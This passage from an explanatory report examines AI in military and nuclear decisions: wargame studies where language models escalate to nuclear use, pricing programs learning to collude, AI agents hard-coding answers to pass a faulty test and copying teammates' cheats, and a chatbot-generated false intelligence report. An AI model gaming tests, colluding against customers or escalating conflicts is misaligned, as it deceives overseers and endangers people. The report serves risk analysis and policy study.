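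The remedies with the best support make people think before they see or accept the advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some participants answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who received the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes. They also disliked the designs that helped most. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite also favours designs that make people verify the output independently, and warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. All these remedies take time that a supervisor of a fast system does not have.

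### How long drivers need to take over

In driving-simulator experiments, the car drives itself until an alarm signals the driver to take over, and the experimenters time the response. In a 2019 analysis, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies and found an average response time of 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had a phone in their hands or were looking at something else, and faster when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

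A car doing 80 km/h travels 60 metres in 2.7 seconds, so the average driver would respond too late to avoid the stationary car 47 metres ahead in the earlier braking example. Drivers also take much longer to steer steadily again than to touch the controls. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that it took them 35 to 40 seconds. In another simulator study, by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those with seven, but drove worse.

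Drivers probably take longer to take over on real roads than in the laboratory. Volunteers know that the researchers want to see a takeover and rarely wait more than an hour for one, whereas Uber's operator in Tempe had watched the same route on dozens of trips. Earlier warnings help, but the car can give them only if it recognises early enough that it cannot cope, which Uber's software did not.

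### Language models in simulated crises

If people are too slow, an AI model could make the decision instead. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one run all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear war.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study led by Max Lamparth, compared models with more than 100 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The game had no nuclear options, so its results can't serve as a human baseline for the nuclear games that followed.

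In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two models, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each led a nuclear-armed state. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from a list of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

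All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more severe one turned it into all-out war. Payne included the rule to represent accidents and miscommunication. A model can therefore cause a nuclear war even when it chooses an action just short of one.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model may look safe until time runs short. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and he acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The prompts also encouraged boldness, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

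*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint with a different format. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear force 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

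The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A majority vote among repeated runs would remove only the nuclear answers that a model gave in a minority of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

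*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that a single line of a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the figure to 93 per cent. Changing "English" to "Japanese" in that instruction, with the rest of the prompt still in English, lowered it to 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

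GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its record depends almost entirely on the task.

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a crisis of up to 40 turns | In 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state through a crisis with a fixed end | In 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | In under 2% of answers |
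| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | In 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it only one. But they show that no single rate can be treated as the model's propensity to start a nuclear war. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so some of the launches may be game moves that the model would not recommend in a real decision. Designers of an automated launch system would still have to know which behaviour they would get, and a small change in their instructions might alter it. Newer models have replaced those in these studies and may behave differently.

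### AI traders and pricing programs

Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether automated trading programs will learn to collude against customers and whether they will crash together. The evidence for collusion is much stronger.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers. Each program had access only to past prices and its own profits, and the programs could not communicate. They still learned to keep prices high, and typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to deter undercutting by punishing it, as human cartels do.

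Those programs needed a very long period of trial and error, but Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that sellers run by GPT-4 reached high prices quickly. They also found that small changes in the wording of the sellers' instructions affected how high the prices went. Some evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The study inferred adoption from pricing patterns.

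Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behaviour among simulated share-trading programs. Some learned to hold back because aggressive trading provoked retaliation. In noisier markets, a few unlucky losses led each program to conclude wrongly that aggressive trading was unprofitable, so it stopped trading aggressively. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake, which happened to be profitable for them as a group.

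Experiments on whether AI traders would crash a market together are more reassuring than regulators' warnings suggest. Anne Hansen and Seung Lee, of the US Federal Reserve, repeated a classic herding experiment in 2025, using language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. In another simulated market, language models kept prices closer to an asset's real value than human traders usually do, but their strategies also varied less, which could be dangerous if a shock made them all sell. Neither market included borrowed money or forced sales, which drove the crypto crash of October 2025, so the experiments cannot show how AI traders would behave in such a crash.

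### Whether many agents are many checks

One way to replace a human supervisor is to have several AI agents check one another's work. Earlier studies found that separate models often make the same mistakes even without interacting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code that produced the answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. He tested 20,111 agents running on six commercial models across 17 experiments, and added two open models in some comparisons. Most of the detailed results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

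Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each had an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, all three would cheat about three times in 10,000. If the second and third each followed an accepted cheat 94 per cent of the time, all three would cheat about six times in 100, or 180 times as often. The calculation is rough, partly because the teams' instructions also differed, but it shows how little protection a second and third agent add once they can see what the first one did.

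Catching cheats deterred other agents less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

The results varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test. An agent checking a missile warning would have no such test to pass, so the exact rates would not apply. Even there, several agents can serve as separate checks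 only if each gives its verdict before seeing the others'.

### Whether automated nuclear threats are more believable

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used three British surveys to test whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such a response. The first survey included an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision, which the other two omitted to make the test harder.

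| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems likelier to carry it out | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference, about 39% either way |
| Less support for defying it | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Accidental launch seems likelier | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

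The public found the automated threat more believable in both surveys. The politicians did not, yet they were less willing to defy it. They may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down. With only 117 respondents, the result could also be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That describes the first survey fairly but oversimplifies the results of all three.

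The surveys described a threat meant to protect an invasion, so the results may not apply to a system built for retaliation, such as Perimeter. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. A real government could rarely be so certain, and would not know whether someone in Moscow could still switch it off. Russia could remove that doubt only by showing that nobody could stop the system, even if a false alarm triggered a launch.

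## AI in nuclear warning and command today

AI is entering nuclear command at a stage before launch, where it sorts and interprets the information people use to decide whether an attack is real. As far as outsiders know, no country lets an AI system fire nuclear weapons. The automatic launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys was hypothetical.

### Public evidence on AI in nuclear systems

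Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the military term for the people and equipment that detect an attack and carry launch orders. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the United States is clearly giving AI for nuclear operations a lower priority than other uses. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks, but the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

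American warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that could give software more of this work. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would filter out false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine data from many sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

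| Function | What AI does or would do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Judges from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile | In development in 2024 |
| Data fusion | Combines satellite, radar and other intelligence | Plans announced in 2026 |
| Fault detection | Looks for readings that suggest a broken sensor | A proposal |
| Network defence | Protects NC3 from cyberattacks | Some work under way |
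| Planning and decision support | Summarises intelligence and suggests targets | In use in conventional war; any nuclear use is secret |
| Launch decision | Would order or carry out a launch | No known use |

Neither of the two projects would control any weapons, and neither announcement shows that the software is already part of the warning system.

Russia and China disclose much less about how far they have adopted AI in their nuclear systems, and any firm claim about it would be a guess. Official statements from either country would not be enough to establish this, just as Russian statements about Perimeter do not establish whether a crew still makes the final decision.

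A list of projects inside NC3 also understates AI's influence. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations in conventional wars. These uses can affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions, even if NC3 itself contains no AI. An incident in the Middle East in 2026 shows how that could happen.

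### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described the incident for CNN. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report had warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account:

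1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air.
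5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources, two of whom described the boarding party and two the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

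Many outlets repeated the story, but they all drew on CNN, so their reports do not corroborate it. They also differ on who found the error. Ynet credits officials who decided to examine the report, and the Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN did not make clear how the error was discovered.

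One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, American forces would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating until one of them used nuclear weapons. Commanders could also recall the aircraft, unlike a missile. The incident provides little evidence of how close the two countries came to war, but better evidence of how easily a false report can pass through a military organisation.

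The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's answer formatted as an official report looks like the work of professionals who have checked their sources, so readers doubt it less than they would the same answer in a chat window. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford University, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". She thinks AI makes it easier for such officers to feel confident and harder for them to see where their information came from.

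People caught the error, but only after others had accepted it and aircraft had taken off. Without knowing how many AI-assisted reports the military circulates, or how often analysts make similar mistakes unaided, nobody can say whether AI has made such errors more common.

### Minab and the Maven system

The ship incident ended without harm. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported that an American strike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

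The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported, citing an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images showed a playground and that some American intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. One analyst had written a note about the changes, but targeting staff missed it because their systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

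In the war on Iran, American forces chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

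It is not established what part AI played in choosing the school. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October 2026, and the available accounts come mostly from unnamed officials:

- The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew the conclusion in its title from its own sources.
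- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in the choice of target.
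- A Bloomberg investigation in September, which EconoTimes summarises, found that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. It did not report that the software ordered the attack.
- Three sources told CNN that the targeting software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

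Nearly all of these accounts could be true together. An outdated record is a human failure, and it could have misled even planners working with paper maps. Maven may then have passed the mistake on faster, to people who had less time to question it. If the last account is right, the software flagged the record as doubtful and staff went ahead anyway, which complicates the idea that they simply trusted the machine.

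Speed matters because even an accurate list contains errors if it is long enough. If 99.9 per cent of entries are correct, a list of 1,000 targets will include one mistake on average. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work more slowly if they start before the war. Half an hour on each target would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the school, and linked this to staff cuts. No technology forced the Pentagon to make those cuts.

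More reviewers would have helped only if they had looked at something other than the outdated record. According to Semafor, the people who did review the target had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old and new satellite images. Keating writes that Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, and Central Command now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could catch a similar mistake if they use recent images, but rereading the same database would only confirm it.

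### What governments have promised

A person apparently approved the Minab strike, and people approved the plan to board the Chinese ship. Both operations would therefore have met a simple requirement for human control, which governments have also promised for nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the principle too. According to Scharre and Depp, the two leaders publicly agreed that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons, which they call a valuable first step. According to Keating, the leaders stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating's version is narrower, since an AI system without launch authority might still control most of what a president knows.

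In November 2026 the British government called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but it is only a proposal so far.

What a promise of human control achieves depends on how much it asks of the human.

| What the promise requires | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A person authorises the launch | A machine that fires by itself | A president who has only an AI system's word that an attack is under way |
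| A person also judges whether the warning is real | Passing the machine's verdict straight to the president | An officer who sees only the machine's summary |
| That person also has information the machine has not processed | Reliance on a single combined picture | Mistakes that affect both sources |

A promise about who launches nuclear weapons clearly covers only the first row. But in the rough calculation based on Barrett and colleagues' method, officers who judged warnings reduced the risk far more than leaders who made the final decision. A government could automate the officers' role without breaking the promise.

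Human approval can also become a formality. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas. According to the magazine, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war in Gaza, although up to a tenth of its identifications were wrong.

None of these commitments includes inspections, and it is hard to see how they would work. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a launch program requires human approval. That depends on the program's code and settings, which a government could change as soon as the inspectors left. Showing the code to a rival might also reveal how to disable the system, a fear that helped keep Perimeter secret.

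A promise that nobody can verify may still be useful. It gives officials a reason to reject proposals for automatic launch, and it would embarrass a government caught breaking it. But it does little to reassure an enemy in a crisis, when officers on each side have to guess what the other side's machines will do.

### Whether AI would make warnings more reliable

People can support AI in nuclear warning without supporting automatic launch. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help officials understand how a conflict might escalate, but that responsible governments cannot let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Agahi also presents AI as an aid to operators and suggests several ways it could reduce false alarms. The earlier alarms offer a rough test of her suggestions.

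| Proposed use of AI | False alarm it might have stopped | False alarm it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each object by speed, shape and altitude | The moon's echo, 1960 | The Soviet training launches of March 1980, which were real missiles |
| Compare heat signals with those of known missiles | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | The simulated attack of 1979, which reportedly included satellite messages |
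| Look for unusual sensor readings | No clear case | The faulty circuit of June 1980, when the sensors were working |
| Combine satellites, radar and other intelligence | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, if someone had entered Norway's notice | Any error in the software that combines them |

AI would probably have helped most with alarms in which a sensor misread a real object, but the two largest American alarms had other causes. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several false alarms, and argues that AI could recognise a faulty sensor. But the circuit that failed in June 1980 was not in a sensor, and NORAD used ordinary software to guard against a repeat.

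Agahi also accepts that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, which was the Russian radar crew's difficulty in 1995.

AI could also save time, but only at some stages. In Marsh's model, computers evaluate the first satellite signal in half a minute, so even instant processing would save very little. The wait for radar confirmation is longer, but faster software would not shorten it, because the radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. AI may save more time in explaining an alarm once it has appeared.

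The formula for unexplained alarms gives a rough idea of the benefit. It left 40 per cent of alarms resembling a submarine attack on the United States unexplained at the deadline. If AI halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes, the share would fall to

e^(−3.25 ÷ 1.75) ≈ 16 per cent.

That would be a large improvement, but if commanders also used the faster analysis to halve the deadline, the share would go back to 40 per cent. AI therefore gives leaders more time only if governments let them keep the minutes it saves.

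AI could also make a person too confident in a false warning. In the earlier example of a calm week, a warning raised the chance of an attack from one in a million to about 0.1 per cent. Suppose that warning comes from a satellite, and an AI system then analyses the same data and reports an attack. If the officer mistakes this report for independent evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 50 per cent. If the AI system has only repeated what the satellite showed, the estimate should stay at 0.1 per cent.

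A false intelligence report could do similar damage. NORAD's old rule, as Blair described it, let intelligence count as one of the two sources needed for high confidence in an attack. Whether a similar rule still applies is secret. If one does, a bad sensor reading and a report like the one about the Chinese ship could together satisfy it, even if the report did not come from a nuclear system.

### The pressure to decide faster

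At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics of AI targeting warned that it may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative has the same worry about nuclear weapons. If AI shortens decision times so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up, it is unclear how much control they still have.

Competition could produce this result even if nobody wants it. According to the Jerusalem Post, American officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in AI if it may one day have to fight China. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, promising to remove bureaucratic barriers and give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. Several officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government.

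For now this pressure falls mainly on conventional forces. Among nuclear powers, it is strongest on a government that wants to launch its land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. Such a government could reduce the pressure without any agreement on AI by giving up that aim, but planners have been reluctant to risk losing the missiles.

### Fail-safe reviews and independent checks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether anyone could use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The organisation argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.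 A useful review would need experts in both AI and nuclear operations because, as the organisation points out, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

The history of NORAD's computers supports the case for review but also shows its limits. GAO criticised the 427M system before the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but the Air Force accepted it anyway. If reviewers cannot delay a system, their review may only document its problems without preventing them.

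A review every few years suits equipment that changes slowly, but a supplier may update an AI model several times a year, and each update can change the model's behaviour. Reviewers could require a new assessment after every important change, but this would slow repairs. They could not show by testing that a model causes almost no false alarms, because that would take centuries of experience, but they could still look for design faults, such as a test message that resembles a real warning or a switch that once controlled something else.

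A government that reviews its own nuclear forces is unlikely to publish the weaknesses it finds, so its rivals would have to take its word that it had corrected them. Separate national reviews would still reduce the risk, because each country could fix its own faults without the others' agreement.

A more specific safeguard is to keep one channel of sensor data that the AI system never processes. In November 1979, direct sensor data showed officers that an apparent attack was a simulation. A fusion program that replaced separate displays with one combined picture would remove that protection, even if it were usually more accurate. Keeping the separate data would cost little compared with the rest of the warning system, but officers would have to practise reading data they seldom needed.

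The main objection to requiring a second check is that it can also block a true warning. If satellites and radars each detect 95 per cent of real attacks, and miss them independently, only about 90 per cent of attacks will be detected by both. Requiring agreement would then roughly double the number of missed attacks compared with relying on either system alone. An enemy could also blind one type of sensor before attacking. These problems are serious for a government that intends to launch before the warheads land, and much less so for one that can wait.

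The ship incident suggests a simpler measure for intelligence reports, marking every conclusion that came from AI and naming the evidence behind it. A reader could then check the cargo manifest before the aircraft took off. Labels alone would not be enough, because staff who see the same label on every report will stop noticing it, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings at once. Requiring a second analyst to confirm the original evidence before anyone orders an operation would be harder to ignore. This check would also take time, which the officers planning to board a ship probably had but a president facing a submarine attack would not have.
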